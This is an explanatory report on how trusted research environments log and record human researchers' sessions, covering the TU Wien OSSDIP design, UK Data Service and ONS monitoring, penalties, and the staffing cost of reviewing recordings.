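# Session recording and activity logging of researchers in remote secure data environments

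## What a remote research session leaves on record

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away. EU health law calls it a secure processing environment. The data may be hospital records, tax files or survey answers, and researchers usually access them over the internet, from an office or from home. While they work, the system keeps records of their logins, files and commands, and in some places of everything on the screen.

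Before TREs became common, custodians of health data mostly sent the data out. *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), a white paper from Britain's health data research institute, HDR UK, describes how the custodian prepared a dataset for each project and released it to the researchers, who analysed it on their own machines. In a TRE, researchers instead analyse the data where it is held. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. The researcher may publish that patients over 60 on a certain drug went into hospital less often with heart problems, but may not take any individual patient's details out of the TRE.

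Most British TREs describe their safeguards with the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by five questions. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to a 2003 proposal to the board of the UK Office for National Statistics. The questions are about projects (is this an appropriate use?), people (can the custodian trust them to follow procedure?), settings (how much protection does the environment give?), data (is the level of detail right?) and outputs (could the published results expose someone?). Green and Ritchie stress that each is a matter of degree, not a pass-or-fail test. A TRE can offer detailed data, with little more than the names removed, because its other four controls are strict.

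Activity records belong under "settings" in the Five Safes framework, though short definitions of the term may not make this obvious. UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* defines a safe setting as one that prevents unauthorised use. Green and Ritchie's longer list also includes the question of whether anyone would notice a mistake by an authorised user.

Remote desktop software lets a data custodian monitor what researchers do. The analysis runs on a server the custodian controls, while the software shows the server's screen on the researcher's device and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, explains that only "pictures of the screens" travel to the researcher's computer. The data file and the statistics package stay on the server. Shen and Vilhuber, in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*,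 describe a strict version that uses a thin client, an inexpensive terminal without storage that can only display the picture and pass on input. They also note that custodians are much less able to monitor how data are used when researchers hold them on their own machines. With a remote desktop, nearly every action passes through equipment that the operator can log, but the screen images still leave the building.

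### Six records of ten minutes

Anna Berg, a fictional epidemiologist, logs in from her kitchen at 10:00. At 10:01 she opens a file of records on 5,000 hospital patients. She pastes in forty lines of code that she wrote the evening before in R, a statistical programming language, and at 10:04 she runs a regression to estimate how heart admissions vary with age and medication. At 10:06 she opens the same file in a spreadsheet program and scrolls through the patients' records. At 10:07 she photographs the screen with her phone. At 10:09 she asks the TRE to release a table of results, and at 10:10 she shuts her laptop without logging off.

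**Login and connection logs.** The service that checks Berg's password writes the first entry, which records her account name, the time, the internet address she connected from, and that the login succeeded. The recorded end of the session may be less accurate. SAS's *HO1 auditing user activity*, a training exercise for the company's analytics platform, has students look up a user's last login and log-off, and explains that if a user doesn't log off, there is no closing entry until the session times out. With a thirty-minute time-out, Berg's ten-minute session would appear to last forty minutes if she didn't log off.

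The entry also identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. SATRE is a specification for British TREs, written by the community for anyone who designs, builds or evaluates one, as DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* explains. It forbids shared accounts, partly so that operators can log the actions of individuals, and makes multi-factor authentication mandatory. An authorised user can still give the credentials to someone else, as Shen and Vilhuber point out.

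**File-access logs.** The file store or database server writes these logs. Berg's session would produce two entries, one at 10:01 when R read the patient file and one at 10:06 when the spreadsheet program did. The entries show which account opened which dataset and when, but not which patients she looked at or what she did with the contents once a program had loaded them into memory. SATRE only recommends these logs, which is a little surprising, since an operator can meet every mandatory item without being able to tell a hospital who opened its data on a given morning.

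**Command and query logs.** The statistics software or the database records these. Posit's *Auditing Configuration* documents one such log for Workbench, a server product on which many analysts run R. Each entry has a session identifier, the project folder, the process number, the username, a timestamp in milliseconds, the type of entry (prompt, input, output or error) and the text itself. The log would include Berg's full regression command, and the forty pasted lines once she had run them. This is the most useful record for finding out what analysis she did.

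The console log has gaps, most of which depend on its settings. Logging is off until the operator turns it on and chooses whether to record input alone or input and output. Recording output takes far more storage, and any patient rows Berg prints to the console will also appear in the log. In Positron, a newer editor that runs on the same server, only input can be logged. The default limit is 50 megabytes per user, and the software starts a new file at that limit only if the operator has configured it to. The log also covers only the console, so it has no record of Berg scrolling through the spreadsheet at 10:06.

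**Keystroke logs.** Software can capture keystrokes on the server that Berg is using or at a proxy, a relay through which her connection passes. Delinea's *Working with Session Review*, the manual for a commercial recording product, describes both methods. According to the manual, the log contains the keys a user pressed, so when Berg pastes her forty lines, it records Ctrl+V instead of the code. The one exception it lists is a connection type that records text pasted with a keyboard shortcut if the operator has let the clipboard pass through. Actions taken with the mouse do not appear in a keystroke log.

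Operators would prefer not to have passwords on file. SIMP's *Session Audit*, a documentation page for a Linux server security toolkit, describes two recorders that stop recording whenever the terminal hides what the user types, as it normally does at a password prompt. According to the same page, they will still record a password if a badly written script displays it. By default, SIMP applies these recorders to privileged accounts, which belong to administrators more than to researchers like Berg.

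**Screen video.** Delinea's product takes a screenshot every second and joins the images into a video, which an administrator can watch live or play back later. Berg's session would produce about 600 images. They would include the code she pasted, and they are the only one of the six records that would show her scrolling past individual patients. TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, has built a system around such video. The video omits anything that never appears on the display, such as a script running in the background, and at one frame a second it can miss some of what a person scrolls past quickly. Video is also slow to search, so Delinea offers keystroke data as an index.

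*AU-14 Session Audit*, a control in the US government's catalogue of security measures, treats session recording as an addition to ordinary event logs and calls for organisations to consult legal counsel when developing and using it.

**Records of requested outputs.** Berg cannot save her table directly to her laptop. She submits it to output checking, the inspection of results before they may leave, through a controlled exit that operators call an airlock. Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed 22 TRE operators, most of them British. The best airlocks they came across produced an alert with the username, internet address, date, time, file name and file size. Thirteen of 19 TREs also kept a copy of what they had released. A checker typically looks for small groups. Seven of the 22 operators required at least five people in each cell of a table, two required ten, and eight varied the minimum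 by study.

The kept copies matter because two tables that are each safe to release can disclose information about a patient when combined. Kavianpour and colleagues describe a subgroup of 26 patients in one release and 27 in the next. Either table would pass, but subtracting one from the other gives information about the extra patient. The value of an output record also depends on how well the output was inspected. Operators described looking for data hidden in white text on a white page or embedded in analysis code. Nine of the 22 said that algorithms, software and scripts are very hard to check because a malicious user can hide individual records in them.

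None of the six records shows the photograph taken at 10:07, because the phone is not connected to anything the operator runs. SATRE calls for prevention of unauthorised removal "to a reasonable extent" and mentions pictures of the screen as something an operator may be unable to stop. One TRE in the interviews used a monitoring program to detect screenshot tools on the researcher's laptop, but that does nothing about a camera held in front of it. Operators who worry about what happens in the researcher's room have to rely on rules or require on-site work. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* permit researchers to show their screen only to people with approved access to the same data, which depends on the researcher's honesty. The Hungarian statistical office, KSH, offers a Safe Centre where researchers work on site under cameras, which lets it see the room but loses the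 convenience of remote work.

### What the records are for

Operators keep these records for four different purposes, and a system that is good for one may be useless for another.

Deterrence needs the least technology. Berg may leave her phone in her pocket if she believes that someone could later ask why she was scrolling through patients. For this to work, she has to know about the recording and think that somebody looks at it. Kavianpour and colleagues recommend monitoring programs as a way to reduce misuse, but they base this on the professional opinion of operators rather than a measured effect.

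To raise an alert, a program has to examine log entries as they arrive and pick out the ones that deserve attention. In one arrangement described in the interviews, an abnormal pattern triggered an email to the technical team and the data owner. This works for an attempt to export a forbidden file, but flagging Berg's spreadsheet is much harder because researchers are there to look at data. Many of the TREs had little or no automated auditing.

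Reconstructing an incident requires the full set of records. Suppose that a newspaper prints the details of one of the 5,000 patients. The file-access log lists the accounts that opened the data, the command log shows what each account ran, and video may show who had that patient on screen. A gap of an hour can ruin the reconstruction. So can an administrator who is able to edit the entries, which is why there is interest in append-only logs, where nobody can change or remove old entries. In 2022, two of the TREs that Kavianpour and colleagues studied had a complete audit log from log-on to log-off, and another was planning to log enough to reconstruct a breach.

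The last purpose is to prove compliance to a data owner, such as the hospital that supplied Berg's file. HDR UK asks TREs to collect logs of access and activity and to publish how they review them, by hand or by machine. The hospital wants to know that nothing went wrong, which is hard to prove from a log because a missing entry can mean either good behaviour or poor logging. None of the operators interviewed had had an incident they were obliged to report to the authorities. That is somewhat less reassuring because some operators cited as a weakness an audit trail too poor to show what researchers had done, so a study could drift from its approved purpose without anyone noticing.

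### Blocking and recording

Security specialists divide safeguards into preventive controls, which stop an action, and detective controls, which reveal it as it happens or afterwards. SATRE's mandatory list includes many preventive controls. Operators must stop users copying data out through the clipboard, block outbound internet connections by default, and have an approval process for anything that leaves. Some TREs also disable printing, external drives and the command prompt. Output checking is preventive too, because a table can't leave until the check is complete.

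A log can help detect a data leak, but it cannot prevent one on its own. Posit's session log, for example, has an entry type for files that a user downloads from the server to a web browser. If an operator left that download function open to a researcher's own laptop, the log would record the file name and exact time, but the researcher would already have the file. This matters for confidential data because nobody can recall a copy once it is out. An alert helps only if a person or program can cut the connection before the transfer finishes.

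Blocking cannot replace recording, partly because users can get round some blocks. Kavianpour and colleagues report that some TREs try to stop users pasting text in, and that a knowledgeable user can get round this with a single command. The larger reason is that research requires access. Berg has to be able to open the patient file, and when she scrolled through the rows at 10:06, she may have been checking for coding errors or looking for a neighbour. The mouse movements are the same, so no setting can permit one and forbid the other. An operator with a recording can at least ask her about it afterwards.

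## Full screen and command recording in the TU Wien system

OSSDIP (Open Source Secure Data Infrastructure and Processes) is a trusted research environment (TRE) from TU Wien that any institution can download and install. *OSSDIP* (Weise, Kovacevic et al., 2022) describes each of the system's machines, including those that record what researchers do. The paper is this detailed because published accounts of similar systems are mostly abstract and give institutions little help in building one.

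The design grew out of an older Austrian system called DEXHELPP, which by 2022 had been running for almost ten years. Owners deposited health data there and decided which analysts could use which records, and the system logged access for audits. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a national board of experts found that it could not get essential data because the owners had privacy or commercial reasons not to hand it over. TU Wien's *Open Source Secure Data Infrastructure and Processes (OSSDIP)* describes how the university used its experience with DEXHELPP to set up a secure system for the board in less than two weeks. That version was "handcrafted" for one site, and OSSDIP is the cleaned-up, documented version that others can install.

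### The path from laptop to data

Suppose Anna Berg, the fictional epidemiologist, wants to study her 5,000 patients in OSSDIP. She tells the hospital that owns the data who she is, what she wants to find out, and which data and software she needs. If the hospital approves, she signs a data access agreement that forbids her to download the data or try to identify anyone in it, and requires her to keep it confidential and accept extensive monitoring.

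The full dataset is kept on the Data Node, a central store that is disconnected from the network most of the time. A database administrator connects it briefly, copies out the part the hospital has approved, and disconnects it. Berg's copy might contain ages, medication and heart admissions but no addresses. It goes onto a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a larger one) that the operator creates for her project alone. The system also saves the database query that selected her data, with a timestamp, so the hospital can later rebuild the same subset.

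To reach this analyst machine, Berg first connects to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the system. The firewall then lets her reach only one address, that of a remote desktop machine the operator has also created for her. The desktop machine holds no patient data, does not allow copy and paste, and can connect onward only to the analyst machine, using SSH. SSH is the standard way to run commands on another computer over an encrypted link. Weise and colleagues put the desktop machine in the middle because someone with a direct connection to the analyst machine might be able to tunnel files out.

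The desktop machine is also a convenient place to record, since everything Berg types and sees passes through it. It sends the video stream and all her interactions to a Monitoring Node, which also receives a record of activity on the analyst machine.

When Berg wants to publish a table, she puts it in an export folder. The system administrator moves it to another temporary machine, where the hospital inspects it and decides whether to release it. Analysts can ask to export trained models in the same way as figures and charts. At the end of the project, the operator destroys both of Berg's machines and disables her account. TU Wien's *System*, the project's technical documentation, gives a default life of 100 days for an analyst machine, with a notice on day 93 in case the analyst wants an extension.

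Analyst machines are almost completely isolated, but they can contact approved licence servers, which some commercial software requires. According to the documentation, they are also allowed to read from the servers that supply software packages.

### Protecting the logs from administrators

Weise and colleagues try to stop administrators from editing the records, partly through the way they store the logs and partly by dividing the administrators' work.

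The Data Node has its own recorder, the Data Monitoring Node, which has no other network connection. Sending the Data Node's logs to the main Monitoring Node would defeat the purpose of disconnecting the Data Node, because it would require a standing link to a machine connected to the researchers' network.

The logs are append-only, but on an ordinary Linux machine this is fairly weak protection because the root account, which has full control, can switch the restriction off. Administrators can log in to the Data Monitoring Node only over SSH, so Weise and colleagues configure SSH so that even root cannot lift the restriction. They make an exception for routine log rotation, when the system briefly lifts the restriction to close an old log file and start a new one. They say the logs would ideally go to write-once storage, hardware that cannot overwrite stored data.

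OSSDIP has a database administrator for the Data Node and a system administrator for almost everything else, and nobody may hold both jobs. This separation is meant to protect the monitoring records. If a database administrator changes a patient's diagnosis in the central store, the Data Monitoring Node records the change, and an administrator who also ran the monitoring machines could try to remove that record. Physical access is split similarly, so one operator can open the server rack and another holds the key card to the room. Two people who cooperate could still defeat these controls, but one person would find it much harder.

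The version that institutions can download protects the logs less well than the design in the paper. Its Monitoring Node is a virtual machine on a platform managed by the system administrator, who could in principle delete the machine and all its logs. For real use, Weise and colleagues want at least three physical servers, with one for the Monitoring Node alone. They also describe a separate Key Node, controlled by the database administrator, for the password that unlocks the encrypted disks. According to its documentation, the downloadable version instead uses a key manager where the system administrator deposits the key.

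Installation can also weaken the separation between the system administrator and the database administrator. In TU Wien's *Getting Started*, the system administrator runs the set-up and then passes the database administrator a file of connection credentials, without saving a copy. The guide recommends that the database administrator supervise and type in their own new password. If an institution skips this step, one person may hold the credentials for both roles, even though the roles are formally separate.

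Append-only storage also cannot protect log entries that never arrive. The sample settings in the documentation send log messages by UDP, a network protocol that does not confirm delivery, although a later passage on the same page specifies TCP, which does. An institution would benefit from checking which protocol it uses, because a message sent by UDP can be lost without anyone noticing.

### What the system logs missed

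Weise and colleagues noticed early on that system logs alone were not enough for a later investigation, because they recorded what the infrastructure did but too little to understand what the person had done. For Berg's session, they would show that the VPN accepted her login and that an SSH connection opened between her two machines. An investigator could not tell from this whether she had run a regression or looked up a neighbour.

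They therefore added recordings of the remote desktop and of the shell, the text window in which a user types commands. *Shell activity logging and auditing in exercise environments of security Lectures* (Pritz, 2019) describes a shell recorder built for a teaching lab at the same university, where students practised attacks on deliberately vulnerable machines. The recorder logged everything that passed over the students' SSH connections in both directions, so staff could replay a session and see both the commands and the machine's responses. Weise and colleagues mention a logged shell history, which on most systems contains only the commands.

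The video is necessary because analysts do much of their work outside the shell. OSSDIP analysts can use graphical programs such as RStudio, an editor for R, and the shell history does not record the R commands they type there. An investigator would have to find those commands in the video or in an R console log.

Recording an analyst's screen is more intrusive than logging a server, and the analyst has to agree to it in advance. Analysts who do not accept the conditions get no access, so their choice is limited. Privacy law may restrict screen capture even if the analyst has agreed to it. Weise and colleagues' design also monitors administrators and the organisation that runs the system, because the data owner and the analyst both have to trust it.

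### Automatic detection and access to the recordings

Weise and colleagues discuss only one pattern in any detail, which is barcodes. An analyst could write a script that displays rows of data as barcodes, then scan them with a phone. OSSDIP forbids installing software packages that generate barcodes. If an analyst tries it anyway, the data owner can search the logged commands for the names of known barcode tools or check the video for barcodes.

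Searching for names takes little effort and would probably catch someone who did not know about the rule, but it would miss a script that contains none of the listed names. Checking the video is a better test because the barcode has to appear on the screen to be useful, but Weise and colleagues do not describe a program that does this. They also keep a copy of all the code installed on the analyst machine at the start, so a reviewer can compare later activity with it.

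Most of the automatic detection is still only planned. The TU Wien paper's conclusions call for continuous analysis of the video and logs, with alarms and automatic responses to suspicious activity. The hard part is defining what counts as suspicious, and the paper specifies only barcodes.

The data owner has the widest access to the records. In Berg's case, the hospital could follow its data from import to deletion, inspect everything that happened on her analyst machine, and lock her account at any time. *Open Source Secure Data Infrastructure and Processes for Life Sciences (OSSDIP4LIFE)* (2021), a project presentation, confirms that the owner also gets the screen recordings. The organisation that runs the system, which is often the owner itself, also monitors the sessions.

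I think giving the owner the recordings is a good way to prove compliance, because the hospital can check Berg's work directly instead of relying on the operator's word. It can compare what she did with the research question in her application, though someone at the hospital has to find the time to do this.

The recordings also create a new store of confidential data. A video of Berg scrolling through patient records is a copy of those records, and the Monitoring Node stores it outside the disconnected Data Node. Weise and colleagues give every analyst machine an expiry date but set none for the recordings made on it.

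### Accidents and deliberate leaks

The design mainly guards against researchers' mistakes. Weise and colleagues say they worry less about a researcher who sets out to steal data than about accidental loss, re-identification by linking datasets, and use for unauthorised purposes. They cite a conference paper on remote access to official statistics that attributes researchers' attempts to get round output checks to "a combination of enthusiasm and ignorance".

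The recording hardly matters for many accidents, because preventive controls would work equally well without it. If Berg forgets that her results file has patient rows at the bottom, she still cannot paste it into an email, and the hospital can inspect it before release. She also cannot carelessly reveal addresses, because her copy of the data doesn't contain any.

The recording is more useful when Berg uses approved data in an approved program for a purpose the hospital never approved. Suppose she has permission to study heart admissions and becomes curious about whether one of the drugs affects pregnancy. A firewall can't stop her, because the columns she needs are already on her machine, and output checking won't catch the analysis if she never exports the result. The commands and the video would show it plainly, since someone who doesn't realise she is breaking a rule has no reason to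 hide it. The same applies if she filters the table by a neighbour's age and medication to see what comes up.

The design is much weaker against a deliberate thief, as Weise and colleagues concede. The isolation limits the analyst to viewing the data, but an adversary can still take screenshots while paging through a table. As with Berg's photograph at 10:07, the recording would not show the capture itself, but it would show which patients were on display and when. That could help the hospital work out how many people a leak might affect.

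*A QR-Code optical covert channel in an air-gapped secure data infrastructure* (Weise, 2021) tested leakage through the screen in this design and concluded that common analysis tools would probably not detect it.

The project's wording is slightly inconsistent about how much to trust the analyst. In the paper, the data owner gives access to an "identified expert", while the corresponding passage in the TU Wien documentation has "untrusted expert". The difference matters to an institution deciding whether to install the system. These controls suit a known colleague who might misunderstand a rule, but with a stranger who has a reason to steal, the institution would be relying heavily on the analyst's fear of being traced.

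### Fingerprints and watermarks

A data fingerprint is a set of small changes that identifies each recipient's copy of the data. A simplified version for Berg's 5,000 patients would shift the ages of 50 of them by one year. Another analyst would get the same table with the ages of a different 50 patients shifted, and the hospital would keep a list of who got which changes.

If 1,000 of Berg's rows appeared on the internet, about ten should carry her changes, more than enough to tell her copy from the other analyst's. If only 20 rows appeared, the expected number would be 0.2, so usually none would have a changed age. A newspaper story about one patient would almost certainly reveal nothing about the source. The hospital could change more of the ages, but this would make the data less accurate for honest research.

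Later research at TU Wien, which is not part of OSSDIP, addresses the problem of small leaks. Kieseberg's dissertation, *Data leak detection* (2025), builds the fingerprint into the anonymisation. Anonymisation often replaces exact values with ranges, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to choose them. One analyst might see a 43-year-old patient as "40 to 44" and another as "42 to 46". The analysts' copies then differ in many rows instead of a few, and Kieseberg reports that a single leaked record can be enough to detect the leak. The dissertation also develops ways to detect data theft by a database administrator, whom OSSDIP has to trust with the whole central store.

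A screen watermark marks the displayed image without changing the data. The software overlays a pattern on the desktop in real time, using a different pattern for each session. If Berg's screen had carried a watermark when she photographed it, the photo would have included the pattern, and the hospital could have traced it to her account even if it showed only one patient. A watermark would not have helped if she had copied the details by hand, but a fingerprint in the data might have, provided she copied enough rows with altered values.

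Both methods work only after someone finds the leaked copy. A thief who keeps the data private, or sells it to a buyer who does, may never be traced. Both methods identify only an account, though the video could help by showing what that account was doing at the time. Their main benefit may be deterrence, since an analyst who knows every screenshot carries a mark has a reason not to take one.

In 2022, screen watermarking was still future work. It is less clear whether fingerprinting was already in place. Weise and colleagues write that OSSDIP embeds fingerprints when it creates an analyst machine, but their conclusions list the fingerprinting module among the additions for future versions. According to TU Wien's account of the COVID-19 system, analysts received fingerprinted data.

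### Evidence and current use

Weise and colleagues do not measure detection. They staged no leaks to test whether a reviewer would notice, and they give no figures for false alarms or review time. They say that internal audits and comments from users of the earlier health data system shaped the new design, but they do not report what the audits found. Almost ten years of DEXHELPP could have provided some evidence about how often monitoring uncovers a problem. The closest the paper comes to a performance figure is an installation time of 50 to 60 minutes.

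The claim that OSSDIP "significantly enhances data visiting" therefore rests on the quality of the design. I am persuaded that the design keeps data apart and makes logs hard to alter. It is unclear whether anyone would spot misuse in the recordings, since that depends on reviewers and software that the paper mostly leaves to the institution.

Some of the recording system is also missing from the public instructions. As of July 2026, the documentation includes working settings for forwarding system logs, the kind of log that Weise and colleagues found insufficient, but names no program for recording the screen. The entry for the Data Monitoring Node contains only "tbd", although the set-up guide lists that machine among the ones it installs. An institution that wanted the full session recording described in the paper would have to build part of it.

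There is little evidence of how widely institutions use OSSDIP. Weise's 2023 slides, *Repository and Compute Environment for Sensitive Data*, present it as one of TU Wien's research data services and report 66 datasets in the university's ordinary data repository, but give no number of projects or users for OSSDIP. TU Wien's *Secure data infrastructures in research* shows Weise holding a reference version built from eight single-board computers. In July 2026, TU Wien's *OSSDIP*, the project's home page, still described a reference implementation and named no institution running it. The COVID-19 system and DEXHELPP were real deployments, but TU Wien has not published what their monitoring caught.

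## Blanket recording at the UK Data Service and the Office for National Statistics

TU Wien has published a detailed design for recording researchers but little about its use, whereas two widely used British services have published little about how their monitoring works. SecureLab is the TRE of the UK Data Service, a national archive of social and economic data based at the University of Essex. The Secure Research Service (SRS) is the TRE of the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and also holds records from other government departments, such as education and justice. ONS counted 868 current SRS projects in July 2026, and 254 projects had started in the previous twelve months.

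Both services tell users that they are monitored. According to the UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026), the Service records all user activity in SecureLab to detect anything suspicious and to carry out audits. ONS says that it continuously monitors every route into the SRS. Both services monitor all researchers, including those who have given no cause for suspicion.

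### What the services disclose

Each time researchers log in to the UK Data Service's SecureLab, they see a reminder that the Service is recording the session. The *UKDS SecureLab user guide* (2025) names the recorder as SmartAuditor. Researchers connect through software from Citrix, which once sold a screen recorder under that name, so the record is probably a replayable video. The Service does not explain whether it also logs keystrokes, commands or file access.

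ONS's wording, "continuously monitored", is vaguer. It could mean that ONS records video of every session, keeps text logs, or runs a program that checks each connection for an unapproved address. In its access policy, ONS commits to keeping adequate records of access so that it can identify who has access and end that access when it is no longer needed. A list of accounts and permissions would be enough for that.

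Neither service says how long it keeps session records or who reads them. The UK Data Service gives both details for its video footage of researchers in SafePods. These are small secure rooms, usually at universities, where some researchers use its data while a camera films them at the desk. According to its February 2026 privacy statement, a member of staff at the University of St Andrews reviews the footage, and the system deletes it after 30 days unless the Service needs it for a compliance case. For SecureLab sessions, the statement has only the general rule that the Service keeps personal data for as long as necessary.

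The privacy notice for SRS researchers is no more specific. ONS uses their personal data for as long as they have access and then de-identifies or anonymises it, but the notice does not mention monitoring records. This leaves open how long to keep recordings. Recordings deleted after 30 days cannot help an operator investigate a leak discovered a year later, but keeping them indefinitely creates a second store of confidential data.

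In May 2025, the UK Data Service told users that it might in some cases use behaviour recognition software to work out whether someone was breaking the access conditions. The sentence came straight after a passage on room cameras, so it may never have applied to SecureLab sessions. The 2026 statement omits it, and the Service may have dropped the software, never used it, or just tidied the text. Both versions rule out decisions based solely on automated processing, but software could still flag behaviour for a person to judge.

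The UK Data Archive, which hosts SecureLab, is certified to the international security standard ISO 27001, and the UK Statistics Authority has accredited ONS to process data for research. Such an accreditation normally lasts up to five years, according to ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation on the accreditation rules. The certificate and the accreditation are good evidence that someone has examined each organisation's security, but the public cannot learn from them how many recordings anyone watched.

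There is a reasonable case for keeping alert rules secret, since a dishonest researcher could use them to avoid detection. There is much less reason to withhold the retention period or the number of sessions staff review each year. The Service already publishes who reviews its SafePod footage and when the system deletes it, and the same facts about SecureLab seem unlikely to help anyone steal data.

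### The rules and what a server can see

SecureLab users normally have to work from a designated office, on a computer managed by their institution with no screen capture tools running. *How to access controlled data at the UK Data Service* (Clarke, 2026) describes a separate application for working from home, with its own screening and technical checks. ONS sorts projects into three levels. Researchers on a level 1 project must go to an ONS Safe Room, a SafePod or a similar shared facility. Level 2 also allows access from the offices of approved organisations, and level 3 adds the researcher's home. A single level 1 dataset puts the whole project at level 1. ONS forbids all access from outside the UK.

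A server can partly enforce this. SecureLab's firewall blocks computers with unknown internet addresses, so a login from an unknown laptop should fail. The address is less informative when people work from home. If Anna Berg has permission to use SecureLab from home, she connects to her office computer first and then to SecureLab from there, so the connection would come from the office address whether she was in her kitchen or on a train. Her university's connection log would be a better place to check where she was. The same probably applies to the SRS, because home users have to connect through their organisation's network.

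The universities have written their own rules about where and how researchers work. The University of Surrey's *Security and Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) specifically excludes trains and airport lounges. St George's, University of London's *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) requires a privacy screen. The University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for the ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* (Paxton-Denny, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) asks people at home to work in a separate room from the rest of the household if they can. Session records would not show whether they do, but the UK Data Service reserves the right to enter premises and carry out an audit, which would allow someone to check.

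**Copying from the screen.** SecureLab stops users downloading data, printing to a local computer, or pasting anything out. Beyond that, it relies on strict rules. Users may not write down anything from the screen. If they have a question about an odd value, they may not email the value to the helpdesk, but must leave a note inside SecureLab and tell staff where to find it. They may not even discuss a general trend they remember from a session until the UK Data Service has checked and released the result.

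A session recording can't show a researcher writing data on a notepad, memorising it or photographing it with a phone. ONS bans phones during SRS sessions except to receive login codes, and SecureLab users need an authenticator app to log in. Researchers using either service are therefore likely to have a phone with a camera within reach when they start a session.

Server records are most useful for detecting breaches of project limits, because these breaches happen entirely inside the system. SecureLab gives each project its own folder, and a researcher with two projects is not allowed to copy files between them. A file-access log or a video could show such copying. As in OSSDIP, a record of commands could also reveal unapproved research on approved data.

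Output checking may catch the same breach without anyone opening a recording. Two trained staff members examine each SecureLab output, and the Service compares its content with the research proposal. If they find data the researcher had no permission to use for that project, they withhold the output and may impose a penalty. Output checks still miss anything the researcher never asks to release.

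### From retraining to prosecution

The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) sets out the penalties for SecureLab users. The mildest is retraining, followed by suspensions of 4, 6 and 12 months, a permanent ban on controlled data (the confidential tier that SecureLab holds), and a permanent ban on everything the Service offers. The Service can also refer the case to the data owner. The most serious cases can lead to civil or criminal proceedings, and unlawfully disclosing personal information held by ONS carries up to two years in prison.

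Some penalties also apply to the researcher's institution. Someone who shares controlled data with an unauthorised person faces a permanent ban from the data services and research funding of the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds the UK Data Service. Their university can lose access to both for five years, or for one year if SecureLab's security requirements are infringed. These penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise their researchers, but also a reason to want breaches to go unreported. To counter this, the Service treats concealing a breach, including a colleague's, as a breach in itself.

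A researcher who reports an unintentional breach and acts promptly to correct it may receive a lesser penalty, perhaps with further training. The Service is more severe with intentional breaches that it or a third party discovers, and often has no discretion over the penalty. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 protects personal information held by ONS. According to the same policy, ONS has stated that it will always seek prosecution for a breach of the Act unless the disclosure was unintentional and self-reported, or a defence of "reasonable belief" clearly applies.

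This difference in treatment could make blanket recording useful even if staff rarely watch the recordings. Suppose Berg accidentally emails an unchecked figure to a colleague. If she believes there is a record of her session, keeping quiet is risky, while reporting the mistake probably means only that she has to take a training course. The July 2026 guide slightly undermines this incentive by warning that any breach of the terms for controlled data will end the user's access immediately, at least temporarily. A researcher who had read only the guide might well hesitate to report a small mistake.

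A recording could also help to decide the penalty. The Service considers whether the breach was intentional and how much data the researcher disclosed. Video of Berg opening the wrong file once and closing it would support her account of an accident, unlike video of her returning to it three times. Researchers can appeal to the Service's director, who may reduce or increase the penalty but cannot consider one that the data owner imposed. The policy does not state whether a researcher who appeals may see the recording.

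SRS users can also face penalties from their own university. Surrey bans users for one week if they fail three times to complete the booking register after using a secure suite, and for a month if they bring in food or drink. The ban is four months for connecting from home without the university's own connection software or laptop, and six months for bringing an unauthorised device into the suite or failing to report a suspected breach within 24 hours. For the most serious breaches, a panel meets within 14 days and hears from the researcher. Several of these offences, such as bringing food into the suite, leave no trace on an ONS server, so the university has to find them in some other way.

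### No published breach counts

Neither service appears to publish how many breaches it has found. ONS's quarterly figures cover only the number of projects. Its access policy refers to a published SRS Non-Compliance and Breaches policy that explains how it investigates, but an internet search did not find that document. Freedom-of-information requests might also produce a count, but the one in ONS's *FOI reference* (2026) was about malicious emails, ransomware and other outside attacks, which would not include an approved researcher misusing approved data.

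The UK Data Service's compliance policy has two tables of example breaches but no count of actual ones. The Service requires its staff to keep records of incidents and notifies data owners of breaches, so it could presumably produce a total. A breakdown by how each breach was discovered would be even more useful. If nearly all were discovered through self-reports and output checks, the recordings would be mainly a deterrent and a source of evidence. If staff regularly found breaches by watching sessions, there would be a good argument for paying more people to watch. Some hospitals have published measured results from reviewing their access logs, so this kind of reporting is possible.

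### How many people it would take to watch

The ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) has over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of whom are active at any given time, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), a report from ADR UK, a partnership that funds research access to government data. These figures can be used to estimate how much work it would take to review recordings of the researchers' screens, though ONS has not said that it makes such recordings.

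If each active researcher works in the SRS for 5 hours a week, the recordings would total 9,500 hours a week, and watching them all would take about 271 people at 35 hours each. The 5 hours is an assumption, but at 2 hours the task would take about 109 people, and at 10 hours about 543. Playing the video at four times normal speed would cut the 271 to 68, but viewers would miss more.

No research service is likely to hire even 68 people for this. In its 2018 poster *Supporting Access to Secure Data*, the UK Data Service described SecureLab support as "highly resource-intensive" and listed fewer output checks, or none, among the options it had considered. Its staff therefore probably had little time to watch recordings as well.

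A random sample is far cheaper. Reviewing 1% of the hours would take 95 hours a week, or about 2.7 full-time viewers. The trouble is that a small sample usually misses rare misuse. If reviewers pick a share *f* of sessions at random, any particular session escapes with probability 1 − *f*. If a researcher misuses data in *k* sessions, all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of picking at least one is:

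1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of sessions sampled | Full-time viewers | Chance with 1 misuse session | Chance with 10 | Chance with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 13.6 | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 27.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

A 1% sample of sessions would almost certainly miss a researcher who looked up one neighbour on one afternoon, but it would have a fair chance of catching someone who did it every week for a year. Reviewers would have to sample about 26% of all sessions to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of ten misuse sessions, which would take 70 people.

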